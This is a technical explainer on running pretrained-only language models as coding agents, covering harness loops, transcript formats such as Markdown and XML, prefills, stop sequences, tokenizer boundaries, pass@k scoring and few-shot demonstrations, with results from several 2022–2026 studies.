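# Running base language models as agents without chat training

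## What is a base model, and what does an agent harness expect that it lacks?

A base model is a language model after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a network learns to continue text. It has not gone through post-training, the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that teach a model to follow instructions, chat and use tools. Nearly all AI products and agent software run on post-trained models. Agent software gives a language model a task, carries out the actions the model writes, and feeds the results back until the task is finished.

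Researchers have recently begun to run base models as agents too, by changing the text around the model instead of its weights. The results matter to companies deciding which model to develop further, and to evaluators who want to detect dangerous abilities before a training run ends. They are also easy to misread, because a base model can fail at an agent's task for reasons that have little to do with the task.

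### Continuing text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of documents and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable, by minimising the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes a question from an answer, so if the text so far looks like a bug report on a forum, the model may continue it with a post from a second user who has the same bug.

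Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint can generate text, so one training run yields a series of models to test. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine checkpoints from a single run at Tencent.

The pretraining of current base models covers more than the word "base" suggests. In that Tencent run, the second of five pretraining stages already contained question-and-answer and instruction-following data, and the third added records of agents at work. (Late pretraining on selected data of this kind is often called mid-training.) Qwen, Alibaba's model team, labels its Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base "pre-trained only" and says it is not meant for direct interaction, yet the team trained the special tokens that mark off messages in a chat, to make later fine-tuning more efficient. A base model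 of 2026 may well have been trained on many chats and agent runs as documents, but it lacks the further training that would make it reliably write only one side of them.

Software reaches a model through one of two interfaces. A completion interface takes a string and returns a continuation. A chat interface takes a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and returns the next assistant message. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model also continues a sequence of tokens, and that a chat template turns the list of messages into that sequence by inserting special markers around each one. The model has to learn these markers. Two chat models built from the same Mistral-7B base use different ones, and either would do much worse with the other's. The template usually also adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, even a chat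 model may continue the user's message.

A base model often has no chat template. According to *Online Serving*, the manual for the widely used model server vLLM, every chat request returns an error without one. An evaluator can supply a template, but its markers may be rare in the model's training data.

### The loop of an agent harness

The harness, or scaffold, is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the first call to the model, the harness collects standing instructions, tool definitions, some facts about the machine (the working directory and which folders the agent may write to) and the user's request. Each tool definition gives the tool's name, a description and the permitted arguments. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a directory and a time limit. The server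 arranges all this into one prompt and samples from the model.

The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The model cannot run anything itself (Hugging Face, *Tool use*), so the harness has to execute the call. The harness then appends the call and its result, called the observation, to the prompt and samples from the model again. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations is called the trajectory.

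Harnesses differ in how a run ends. In Codex, the loop stops when the model writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call. The template in the *agent config* for CooperBench, a benchmark for coding agents, instructs the model to analyse the code, reproduce the issue, fix it, verify the fix and then submit by running a command that prints a fixed phrase.

### One small bug

Take a Python package with a function `slugify`, which turns titles into web addresses. A user reports that a title with two spaces in a row comes out with two hyphens. The repair is one line in a file called `slug.py`. An ordinary harness might send something like this, with the template's markers left out:

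```
You repair Python code. Work only through the shell tool.
Each reply must be one tool call in JSON.
Tool: {"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "<string>"}}
Issue: slugify("Hello  World") gives "hello--world", expected "hello-world".
When the tests pass, run the command: submit
```

A post-trained model would probably begin by reading the file:

```
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "cat slug.py"}}
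```

The three wrong continuations below are invented examples. In one, the base model writes prose: "This happens whenever the input has repeated whitespace. Several people have reported it since version 2.1." This is a sensible way to continue a bug report, but it takes no action, and what happens next depends on the harness. Codex treats a message without a tool call as the end of the work, so the run ends with the file unchanged. Other harnesses let the run continue. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), on a deliberately small coding agent, describes a format error that adds an error notice to the context and leaves the loop running. A model trained to act on such notices can then recover, but a base model treats the notice as more text to continue.

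The model may also try to act but get the syntax wrong: `{"tool": "bash", "cmd": "cat slug.py"`. Any programmer can see that this is meant to read `slug.py`, but the parser rejects it because it has a missing bracket, an unknown tool and an unknown argument.

The third illustration starts with a correct call to read `slug.py`. The model then invents the output, writing a plausible function body that ends in `return title.lower().replace(" ", "-")` and a report that all tests pass. This does little harm if the harness keeps only the call and discards the rest, but if the invented text stays in the trajectory, every later step relies on file contents that may be wrong.

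Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), mostly at NVIDIA, measured how often this happens in *Before They Can Solve*. They wrote a bridge that turned each request from an agent program into a plain-text transcript ending with a label that announced a tool call. On one base checkpoint, 47.9% of generations continued in prose instead of writing the call. Of those, 56% also fabricated a tool result or a new user message, or roughly a quarter of all generations.

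### Four assumptions

The designers of an ordinary harness rely on four habits that post-training instils:

1. The model obeys an instruction.
2. It keeps to a format.
3. It stops at the end of its turn.
4. It knows when the task is done.

Following instructions is the easiest of these to overlook, because users of chat models take it for granted. Yu and colleagues tried to fix the prose problem by adding a final line to the transcript, in which they stated that the investigation was complete and requested exactly one action that edits the source. Among the generations that still failed to parse, 79% repeated that line as another system message. The line did affect the output, but only as a pattern for the model to continue.

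Models seem to learn to follow the format earlier in training. At the end of the first stage of the Tencent run, Qin and colleagues could parse 88.8% of turns and counted 79.8% of tool calls as valid. After the second stage, which included instruction data, the figures were 99.4% and 97.1%. The harness used a layout suited to base models and opened each run with a few steps from another model's trajectory, so a checkpoint in an unmodified harness without those steps should do worse.

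Chat training teaches a model to emit an end-of-message marker and leave the next turn to someone else. A base model lacks this training, and a transcript that breaks off after a command looks like an unfinished document, so the model is likely to keep writing. The harness can stop it by cutting generation at a chosen string, such as the one that closes a command block.

The last habit is harder to impose. In tests by Qin and colleagues, some base models submitted before changing any source file, and many runs never submitted at all. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base explicitly submitted its work in 20.6% of runs, against 52.2% for the post-trained version. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 26.8% and 89.0%. The comparison is loose because the post-trained models ran in the original harness and the base models in the adapted one. Post-trained Qwen also failed to submit in almost half of its runs,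 so the problem is not limited to base models.

Any of the four can reduce a model's score to zero even if the model could have written the patch. Yu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base only the task statement, and it solved nothing on a benchmark where the post-trained version scores 80.6%. A harness can also hide the cause by treating an empty action as the end of the episode, which records a formatting failure as an ordinary failed attempt. To avoid this, the NVIDIA team made their bridge raise an error.

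### How a run gets its score

That was SWE-bench Verified, the usual benchmark in this field. It consists of 500 real issues from software repositories, which human reviewers have checked. The agent receives the repository and the text of the issue. The grader runs the project's tests on the resulting patch and does not score the agent's reasoning.

Sampling involves chance, so evaluators run each task several times. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over the runs. Pass@k is the share solved in at least one of k attempts. Suppose there are two tasks and eight attempts at each:

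```
Task A: 2 of 8 attempts pass the tests
Task B: 0 of 8 attempts pass the tests
```

Pass@1 is the average of 25% and 0%, or 12.5%. Pass@8 is 50%, since one task of the two fell at least once. For values of k in between, evaluators use an unbiased estimate. With n attempts at a task, of which c succeed, the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains a success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

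where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For Task A and k = 2 this gives 1 − 15/28, about 46%, and averaging in Task B's zero gives about 23%.

For base models, the gap between the two measures can be very large. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base reached a pass@1 of 7.4% and a pass@8 of 24.2%, but there was no task it solved in all eight runs. It could sometimes fix a real bug, but it couldn't be relied on to fix any particular one. Which of these matters more depends on the purpose of the test.

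### Who tests base checkpoints

Developers have to decide which checkpoint is worth the expense of post-training before the abilities they want are visible. They would also like to correct a pretraining run while it is under way, for example by changing the data mix. Ordinary pretraining benchmarks help little with either decision. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) report in *APTBench* that six base models had nearly equal scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points.

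Safety evaluators test the same checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. A training run can last months, and they would rather discover these capabilities midway than after release. A developer comparing two checkpoints only needs to rank them correctly, so a test that underrates both equally does no harm. But underrating is dangerous for an evaluator, who needs to know how capable someone could make the model.

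Instead of running the base model as an agent, both can tune each checkpoint first and test the result in an ordinary harness. Tuning supplies the four habits directly, but it must be repeated for every checkpoint, and the evaluator ends up testing a different model from the one pretraining produced. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with the same recipe for comparison, they trained each on 16.8 billion tokens.

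A static proxy test, in which the model never acts, requires fewer resources than running the model as an agent. APTBench turns successful trajectories into multiple-choice and fill-in questions, such as which plan should come next or what the next command is. Other proxies measure the probability a model assigns to a good trajectory written by another agent. Static tests avoid every formatting problem described above, but they cannot show whether the model, on its own, would open the right file, run the code's tests, or try something else if those tests fail.

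APTBench, a Tencent paper from October 2025, called end-to-end agent tests of base models "not feasible". A year later, several of the same researchers ran such tests on six open base models by rewriting the transcript, without changing the weights. Every model solved some of the tasks.

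## How can an agent's run be written as a document for the model to continue?

The Tencent team's rewriting relies on a base model's ability to continue text. The harness gives the model a document that looks like the record of an agent's run but breaks off partway, and the model writes the next few lines. Qin and colleagues say evaluators should treat base models as "continuation models rather than incomplete chat models". They use no system prompt or chat template, only a single growing text, and the harness controls which parts of it the model writes.

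### Earlier prompts of this kind

The idea is older than agent software. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind got its base model Gopher to hold conversations with a prompt that described its role and opened a dialogue with a fictional user. Good and bad conversations were both common, and the paper stressed that Gopher was still just a language model. Anthropic used a similar prompt that year to make a base model act as an assistant. According to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the prompt took up part of a limited context window and wasted computation each time the model ran. As an alternative, Anthropic fine-tuned the model to behave as if the prompt were there, which changes the weights.

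*A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes a prompt that had most of the parts of an agent prompt. It began with a prologue about an assistant named Socrates who always puts code between fixed delimiters, so that the interface could find the code in a reply. At each turn, a program appended the user's message and then the header "Socrates:", so that the model would continue with the assistant's reply.

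*StarCoder* (2023), a paper on an open code model, includes a prompt that makes the model act as a technical assistant without instruction tuning. It also shows prompts that imitate Git commits, GitHub issues and Jupyter notebooks. GitHub issues made up about 7% of the training tokens and notebooks about 2%. The notebook is the closest of these formats to an agent's run because it alternates between code and its output.

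In a conversation, a person writes the text that the model doesn't, but in an agent's run most of that text comes from a computer. A model that guesses the computer's output will usually get it wrong, so much of the design below is meant to keep the model from guessing.

### Building the prompt

For the `slugify` bug, a harness in the style of Qin and colleagues might send the text below. The layout of the steps is theirs, and the rest is invented for illustration.

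```
# Task
Issue: slugify("Hello  World") gives "hello--world", expected "hello-world".
Goal: fix the source so that the tests pass, then submit.

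## Thinking
The function is probably in slug.py. I will read it first.

<bash>
cat slug.py
</bash>

<observation>
import re

def slugify(title):
    return re.sub(r"\s", "-", title.lower())
</observation>

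## Thinking
```

The layout mixes Markdown and XML. The headings are in Markdown, the light markup common on GitHub, and the thoughts are ordinary prose. Each command and each result is enclosed in named XML tags that mark where it starts and ends. The tags are plain text, so the model needs no special tokens to read or write them.

The text breaks off after a heading, which makes a thought the likely continuation. In this harness a single call to the model produces both the thought and the command that follows it. A good continuation would be:

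```
Each single space becomes a hyphen. The pattern should match a run of spaces.

<bash>
sed -i 's/"\\s"/"\\s+"/' slug.py
```

The model next writes the closing tag `</bash>`, which the harness has set as a stop sequence, so generation ends there. Many model servers omit the stop sequence from the text they return, in which case the harness has to put it back. A parser then extracts the command between the two tags, and the harness runs it in the shell. The harness puts the output between observation tags, adds a new `## Thinking` heading, and calls the model again with the longer document.

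The harness always stops the model's output before the observation, so a model that keeps to the format cannot invent one. The base model in the previous section invented a version of this file that contained `.replace(" ", "-")`, a line the real file doesn't have. If the invention had stayed in the record, the model might next have used `sed` to edit that line, and `sed` prints no error when its pattern matches nothing. The run would then have continued with the file unrepaired but recorded as repaired.

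A stop sequence ends generation only if the model writes it. If the model instead closes the command with three backticks, as in a Markdown code block, generation continues up to the token limit. Qin and colleagues set this limit at 2,048 per step, which is enough room for an invented observation and several more steps. A carefully written parser would reject such a turn, or keep the first command and discard everything after it. Evaluators have to decide how lenient to be, which affects the score.

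Using a shell also avoids some errors that models make with more elaborate tools, because the shell is the only tool and its input is free text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, describes a model that sometimes passed an argument named `date_of_birth` to a tool that required `dob`, which caused validation errors and retries.

The run ends when the model writes a submit tag, when it reaches 30 steps, or when the harness detects that the model is stuck repeating an action. Qin and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens somewhat more than the model's own probabilities do, and cut off any observation longer than 100,000 characters. In their main tests, the document opens with a reference prefix, which consists of three steps from another model's run on the same task.

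When a run starts partway through like this, the record has to match the state of the machine. Yu and colleagues, the NVIDIA team, also start base models in the middle of recorded runs. They rerun the earlier commands in a fresh container, and their software raises an error if a command differs from the recorded one. If they restored only the text, the model would read about earlier edits that were missing from the repository.

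### Chat templates and base models

An evaluator could instead write out a chat template by hand and hope the base model has seen enough chats to follow it. Whether this works depends on the model, and sometimes on how far through training it is.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clearly shows how the effect of a chat prompt can depend on when a checkpoint was taken. The developers reserved special tokens for the assistant's turns, reasoning and tool calls. They set these tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network, at random before pretraining and did not change them until mid-training. A chat prompt given to an earlier checkpoint would therefore contain random vectors where it marks who is speaking. In tests that use chat prompts on a series of Laguna checkpoints, the score could jump at mid-training largely because training of these embeddings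 had begun.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a similar problem. Prompts in the chat format made the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish, so the researchers went back to plain text that began "Answer the following question." Qwen's newer 35-billion-parameter base model might do better, since Qwen trained its chat markers during pretraining.

Whether a plain-text preamble helps depends on the model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models 500 maths questions and had another model judge whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often after a plain-text preamble that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models did best with the bare question, which they answered every time.

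The scores differ just as much. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat template, and 23.8% with four worked examples. With the preamble that helped Llama and DeepSeek, it scored 0.0%. The weights were the same each time, so the zero came from the prompt rather than from an inability to do the maths. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained these models on questions followed directly by their answers, which would make the bare question the prompt closest to their training data.

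Using a single format complicates comparisons between base models, because the format may be common in one model's training data and rare in another's. The scores then reflect how well the format matches each model's training data as well as the model's ability.

### Which notation works best

To compare notations, Qin and colleagues ran two base models three times on each of 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. They wrote the runs in four ways: entirely in JSON, entirely in Markdown, entirely in XML, and in the mixture shown above. Most agent software writes tool calls in JSON, a notation that uses braces and quoted strings.

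| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5 pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5 pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 13% | 14.67% | 30% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 35% | 30.67% | 47% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38% | 38.00% | 52% |
| Markdown + XML | 33.00% | 50% | 42.00% | 59% |

The format alone changed Qwen's pass@1 by a factor of more than seven. An evaluator who tried only JSON would have concluded that the model could hardly fix bugs.

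The gap between JSON and the other formats is far too large to be chance. The mixture's lead over pure XML is probably real, since it appears in both models and on both measures, but its size is uncertain. The lead is 6 points for Qwen and 4 for MiMo. With 100 tasks and three runs each, the standard error on a score of 33% is about 3 to 5 points, depending on how much results vary between runs of the same task.

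Qin and colleagues explain JSON's poor result by its rigidity: the whole interaction, thoughts included, has to fit one strict structure. The repair above shows what this involves. Inside a JSON string, every quotation mark needs a backslash in front of it, and so does every backslash. The short `sed` command becomes

```
{"command": "sed -i 's/\"\\\\s\"/\"\\\\s+\"/' slug.py"}
```

and a single missing backslash either makes the JSON invalid or changes the command. Longer edits are worse, because each line break has to become `\n` and the code no longer looks like code. Markdown and XML let the model write the command as it would appear in a terminal log.

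Small error rates add up over a run. If one unreadable turn ended the run, a model that wrote 99% of its turns correctly would get through 20 turns 82% of the time. At 95% per turn, it would do so 36% of the time. Qwen's results in JSON are compatible with this. Its pass@1 of 4.33% means 13 successes in 300 runs, and its pass@3 of 13% means it solved 13 different tasks, so it solved each of them exactly once in three attempts. In the mixed format it solved 50 tasks, on average in about two runs out of three. However, a model that found the tasks harder for some other reason could produce the same pattern, and the comparison doesn't report the share of turns that the parser rejected in each format.

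In a pure Markdown log, headings mark where a thought or an observation begins, but nothing marks where it ends. Repositories are full of Markdown files, and when the agent prints a README, the README's headings look much like the log's. Qin and colleagues likewise attribute XML's advantage to its explicit boundaries.

None of this shows that JSON is harder for language models in general. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) tested how well models handle structured data. It found that 14 of 15 models did better with JSON than with XML, and attributed this to the amount of code in pretraining. *The Format Tax* (2026) measured how much accuracy tuned models lose when they have to answer in a given format, counting correct answers even if the format was invalid. In one setting, accuracy on maths problems fell by 16.7 points with JSON and 8.9 with XML. In another, accuracy on logic puzzles fell by 7.6 points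 with JSON and 13.6 with Markdown. These were tuned models writing single answers, so the results apply only loosely to a base model in a long run, but they make a universal ranking of formats unlikely.

A rival explanation is the training data. In mid-training, the K2-Horizon developers combined three ways of writing tool definitions with three ways of writing tool calls, and used XML for half of the calls. A base checkpoint from that run would probably handle XML calls well because it had seen so many. If Qwen3.5 and MiMo-V2.5 were trained on similar data, their preference for XML reflects that data. Testing a checkpoint from before mid-training in all four formats would help to separate the two explanations.

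The comparison also doesn't include a run with thoughts in free text and only the action in JSON. Such a run would show whether the harm from using JSON comes from the commands or from the rest of the record. This matters in practice because many existing agent programs accept only JSON tool calls.

### Driving an unmodified agent program

Qin and colleagues patched each harness to use their format, while Yu and colleagues left the agent program unchanged and used the bridge described earlier. The bridge turns a request into a transcript, gets a continuation through the completion interface, and repackages it as the tool call the agent expects, so the agent behaves as if it were connected to a chat model.

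The bridge writes transcripts the same way for every model. The tool definitions come first, followed by the messages in order, each with a plain-language label such as "User:" or "Tool Result:". The bridge removes the random identifiers that agent software attaches to tool calls, because the model could not predict them. It leaves the arguments of a tool call as the agent recorded them, often as a JSON string inside a JSON object. A command can therefore be escaped twice, which turns two backslashes into eight.

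The prompt consists of four parts in a fixed order:

1. The transcript of the run so far.
2. The steer, the added system line that declares the investigation complete and asks for an edit.
3. The primer, which is the header "Assistant (tool call):".
4. The prefill, the first characters of the tool call itself.

The steer declares the investigation complete, which suits this experiment because each test begins just before the step at which a stronger model had fixed the bug. The base model then gets three steps to finish the job. Without the steer, base models tended to keep exploring or to write a script that reproduced the bug. In a run that started from the issue alone, the declaration would be false, and a harness that repeated it at every step would push the model into editing files it had never opened.

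The prefill made base models usable. The steer and the primer were not enough by themselves, as the runaway prose and copied lines in the previous section showed. For an agent that expects JSON, the prefill is `[{"`, the start of a list of tool calls. For an agent that reads commands from a fenced code block, it is the opening fence. After `[{"`, prose is no longer a grammatical continuation, so the model is far more likely to complete the call. The bridge joins the prefill to the model's output and parses the result.

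To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues took eight starting points from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and sampled 48 generations with the prefill and 48 without. With the prefill, the share of generations that contained a readable action rose from 27% (13) to 50% (24), and the share that edited the repository rose from 10% to 27%. The share that copied the steer fell from 19% to 8%. The direction of the effect is convincing, but with only eight starting points tested, the exact gain could easily differ on other tasks.

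The order of the parts matters because the model continues from the end of the prompt. If the prompt ends with a header for a tool call, a tool call naturally comes next. If the steer comes after the header, the prompt ends with a complete system message, and the most natural continuation is another message or more prose. When Yu and colleagues tried that order, only 12% of generations contained a readable action. A chat model would probably handle either order, because it has learned to treat the system message as an instruction wherever it appears.

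Two other settings made a large difference:

- With a limit of 512 tokens per turn, 95% of generations ran into the limit. Doubling it raised the share of readable actions from 68% to 80%.
- A prefill leaves the model no room to think before it acts, so the team tried sampling a short plan first and inserting it into the transcript. This lowered the share from 56% to 38%. Their explanation is that the plan gave the model more transcript to continue.

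These measurements start from different baselines, so the gains cannot simply be added together.

The harm done by planning is surprising because the model also writes a thought before every command in the Tencent format, where even the checkpoint from the end of the first training stage produced readable turns almost nine times out of ten. The two studies used different models and transcripts, and their results don't contradict each other. They leave open whether planning itself disrupts a base model's tool calls, or only a plan written in a separate call and then inserted. `## Thinking` is in effect a very short prefill too, but it opens a thought, and the model has to get from there to the command on its own.

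Stop sequences also depend on the agent. Yu and colleagues found them essential when commands came in fenced blocks, but turned them off when commands came in JSON. They don't explain why they turned them off, but it is probably because JSON has no closing string that is safe to stop at, since braces and brackets also occur inside commands.

### Where a prompt may end

Both formats end the prompt at a place the harness chooses, and moving that place by one character can cause errors. Tokens often contain several punctuation marks. In Python, for example, the closing bracket and colon at the end of a function's first line may form one token. If a prompt ends between them, the model has to produce the colon as a separate token. The two almost never appear as separate tokens in the training data, because the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, would have joined them. So the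 model gives the colon a very low probability even where it is obviously correct.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured how often this can happen and how much it reduces accuracy. In code, at least half of all punctuation marks ended inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers they examined, across six programming languages. They then asked models to copy a snippet of code and supplied the beginning of the copy. Qwen3-32B continued correctly 88% of the time when the supplied part ended at a token boundary, but only 5% of the time when it ended inside a token. Google's base model Gemma-3-4B-PT fell from nearly 100% to 4%. Larger models were no better, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer splits text.

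A prefill can end in the middle of a token. For example, a tokenizer may well store `[{"` as a single token, and a prefill that stopped at `[{` would then make the model unlikely to produce the quotation mark next. Tokenizers differ, so a prefill that is harmless for one model can hurt another's output, and the second model would then score lower in a comparison because of punctuation. The usual advice never to end a prompt with a space has the same cause, since most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it.

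Some remedies don't change the model's weights. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate it again, accepting only continuations that match the removed text. This brought Qwen3-32B to 94% on the copying test. ByteSampler accounts for every sequence of tokens that could cover the end of the prompt. It reached 100% and needed about one extra pass through the model per prompt. The simplest precaution is to run each model's tokenizer on a few complete tool calls and check that the prefill ends where a token does.

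### Unreadable turns

Even with a prefill and a generous token limit, a fifth of the NVIDIA team's generations contained no readable action. The team did not use a second model to repair them, so the scores reflect only what the base model wrote.

When the bridge can't read a turn, it raises an error instead of passing on an empty action, which lets an evaluator separate format problems from failed repairs. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs break off at an unreadable turn and that the model fixes the bug in 15 of the other 60. With empty actions, the evaluator would count 15 successes and 85 failed repairs, which would suggest that the model is poor at fixing bugs. With errors, the evaluator would count 15 successes, 45 failed repairs and 40 runs that never got a proper test, which would suggest working on the format first.

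Leaving out the 40 runs and reporting 25% would be too generous, because format errors may be most common on long, difficult tasks. It is better to publish the number of format errors next to the overall score.

The NVIDIA bridge sends an empty action only when the model has used up its three steps. The agent then exits cleanly and its changes go to the grader. The empty action is harmless here because the attempt is already over.

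Faults unrelated to the model's output can cause the same confusion. When Yu and colleagues sent too many requests to a shared server, some calls returned nothing. The affected runs ended with only the changes from the recorded prefix, so they looked just like failed attempts in the results. One model scored zero while the server was overloaded and 34.7% when the team reran the test. They now keep requests below the server's limit and delete any empty results from an overloaded period, because their software would otherwise treat those runs as complete and never repeat them.

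## What do demonstrations of tool use add, and what do they give away?

A transcript format settles where a thought or a command begins and ends, but the model still has to guess what a good one looks like. An evaluator can show it with a demonstration, which is a worked run on a different task placed at the top of the prompt. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay the same, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. With demonstrations, an agent draws each action from

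p(aₜ | D, q, hₜ),

where D is the set of demonstrations, q is the task, and hₜ is the record of the run so far. The evaluator changes only D.

The reference prefix in the Tencent harness also works as an example, but it comes from a run on the same task, so it may contain some of the work the model is supposed to do.

### What a demonstration contains

For the `slugify` bug, a harness could open the document with an invented run on another bug:

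```
# Task
Issue: parse_date("2024-2-3") raises ValueError.
Goal: fix the source so that the tests pass, then submit.

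## Thinking
I will find where parse_date is defined.

<bash>
grep -rn "def parse_date" .
</bash>

<observation>
./dates.py:14:def parse_date(text):
</observation>
```

The run would go on to read the file, edit it, run the tests and submit. The `slugify` task would follow under a new `# Task` heading. Such a run can help the model in four ways:

1. The format becomes clear, because the model has seen complete steps and can repeat their layout.
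2. The available tools become clear. Here these are a shell and a submit tag.
3. The run contains a working procedure: find the function, read it, change it, test it.
4. The run sets a level of competence. A base model tends to continue a document in the manner in which it began, so competent work at the top should make competent work more likely further down.

Most evaluators would willingly demonstrate the format and the tools, since a model that needs to be shown them may still be able to fix bugs. Whether to demonstrate the procedure is harder to decide, because running the tests after an edit without being shown to do so is arguably part of the skill under test.

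### The prompted agents of 2022

Several of the first language-model agents were base models with a few demonstrations in the prompt. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used PaLM-540B, a Google base model, without changing its weights. They wrote the demonstrations by solving a few training tasks by hand and typing their thoughts next to their actions. For comparison, they also used the same demonstrations with the thoughts deleted.

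| Benchmark | Demonstrations | Thoughts and actions | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia pages) | 6 | 27.4% | 25.7% |
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) | 2 | 71% with the best prompt, 57% on average | 45% with the best prompt |
| WebShop (buying a product that fits a description) | 1 | 40.0% | 30.1% |

Prompting a model with one or two examples beat earlier trained agents on both ALFWorld and WebShop, which explains much of the excitement at the time. The ALFWorld agent had reached 37% after training on 100,000 expert runs for each type of chore, and the WebShop agent had reached 29.1% after training on about a thousand human runs. On HotpotQA, however, access to Wikipedia brought no gain over the 28.7% that PaLM scored when it answered directly from memory.

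The 71% success rate usually cited for ALFWorld is an optimistic estimate of how well a new prompt would do. Yao and colleagues wrote three demonstrations for each type of chore and built six prompts from ordered pairs of them. The prompts solved between 48% and 71% of the 134 test games. Because they chose the best prompt by its score on those same games, the six-prompt average of 57% is a fairer estimate.

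The method also needed a very large model. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, prompting for both thoughts and actions did worst of the four methods tried on HotpotQA, though the combination did best after fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues say prompting did poorly because it is hard for a model to learn both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples.

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to robots. They had code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to complete code, write a short program for each natural-language command. Their prompts began with import lines, which they called hints, that listed the available functions. Separate examples followed, each with a command written as a comment and then the code that carries it out.

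In a simulated table-top world, with one example run per task, the programs succeeded in 97.2% of trials on the kinds of multi-step task covered by the prompt, and in 80.0% on new kinds of task with new objects. A system trained on 30,000 demonstrations scored 78.8% and 0% on the same two sets. Liang and colleagues report that the prompted model struggled with commands much longer or more complex than the examples. They also expected it to have difficulty building a house out of blocks, because no example built a complex structure.

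### Open models in 2023, and what came next

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, tested what demonstrations add when the model already has a tool's documentation. They gave open models documentation for several software tools and asked for the function calls that would achieve a goal. On a tool with 15 functions for searching houses on sale, the base model LLaMA-30B solved none of the 100 test cases with the documentation alone.

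Adding a system prompt that described the format and asked only for code did not raise the score from zero. Replacing the system prompt with three examples raised it to 66%. The examples came from a pool of ten, none of which used the same combination of functions as any test case, so the model could not have succeeded by copying a whole answer.

The models' errors on another tool, which looked up the weather, suggest that they had more trouble knowing how to use the tools than getting the format right. LLaMA failed in 61% of cases. It chose a wrong function in 22%, filled in wrong arguments in 32%, and wrote something that would not run in only 7%. The code model StarCoder failed in 68%, split almost evenly among the three kinds of error. The documentation named the functions but apparently did not make their use clear enough.

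General instruction tuning did not at first give models an advantage at tool use. Given three examples, LLaMA-13B solved 70% of the weather cases, while a version tuned on general instructions solved 62%. Pythia-12B solved 53%, and Dolly, its tuned version, solved none. This soon changed, and in *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), which used ReAct's prompts on ALFWorld, the tuned gemma-2-9b-it outperformed other small open models, including its own base version.

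Agent software kept ReAct's loop of thoughts, actions and observations but mostly dropped the demonstrations, because developers moved them from the prompt into the training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains why its developers did this during pretraining. They first trained a checkpoint on difficult reasoning tasks without tool use. When this checkpoint and a Qwen base model received the same short agent training, the checkpoint did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use runs to the pretraining data closed much of the gap.

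### Examples from the wrong task

ReAct's demonstrations on ALFWorld gave away the procedure for each chore as well as the format. The game has six types of chore, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere, and every prompt contained two examples of the same type as the test game. The model could follow the procedure in those examples with other objects and rooms, but someone had to know the type in advance to choose them.

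*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) replaced both examples with examples of a different type of chore. The format and commands stayed the same, and the types of chore share up to 80% of their actions. The four models tested solved between 23.3% and 56.6% of games with matching examples, but only between 0% and 6.6% with examples of another type.

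Models did worse even when the examples showed a closely related chore. One model solved 52% of a set of games when the examples matched the task, but 9% when the examples put one object in a place and the task was to put two there. The model seems to copy the chore in the example and then stop. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve a similar solution from the prompt rather than reasoning about the new problem.

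The conclusion may be too strong for current models, since the four models tested were GPT-3.5 (in two versions), GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. All four had also gone through post-training. GPT-4 solved only 23.3% of games when given matching examples, far below the older PaLM base model, which suggests that long completion-style prompts worked poorly for chat models. But nobody has shown that base models copy less, and there is no obvious reason why a model trained only to continue text would.

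Copying can also make a model look more capable than it is. If a demonstration ends with a test run and a submission, the model becomes more likely to test and submit, so a count of how often it runs tests partly measures the effect of the demonstration. Comparing the model's commands with those in the prompt would show how much of its behaviour is copied.

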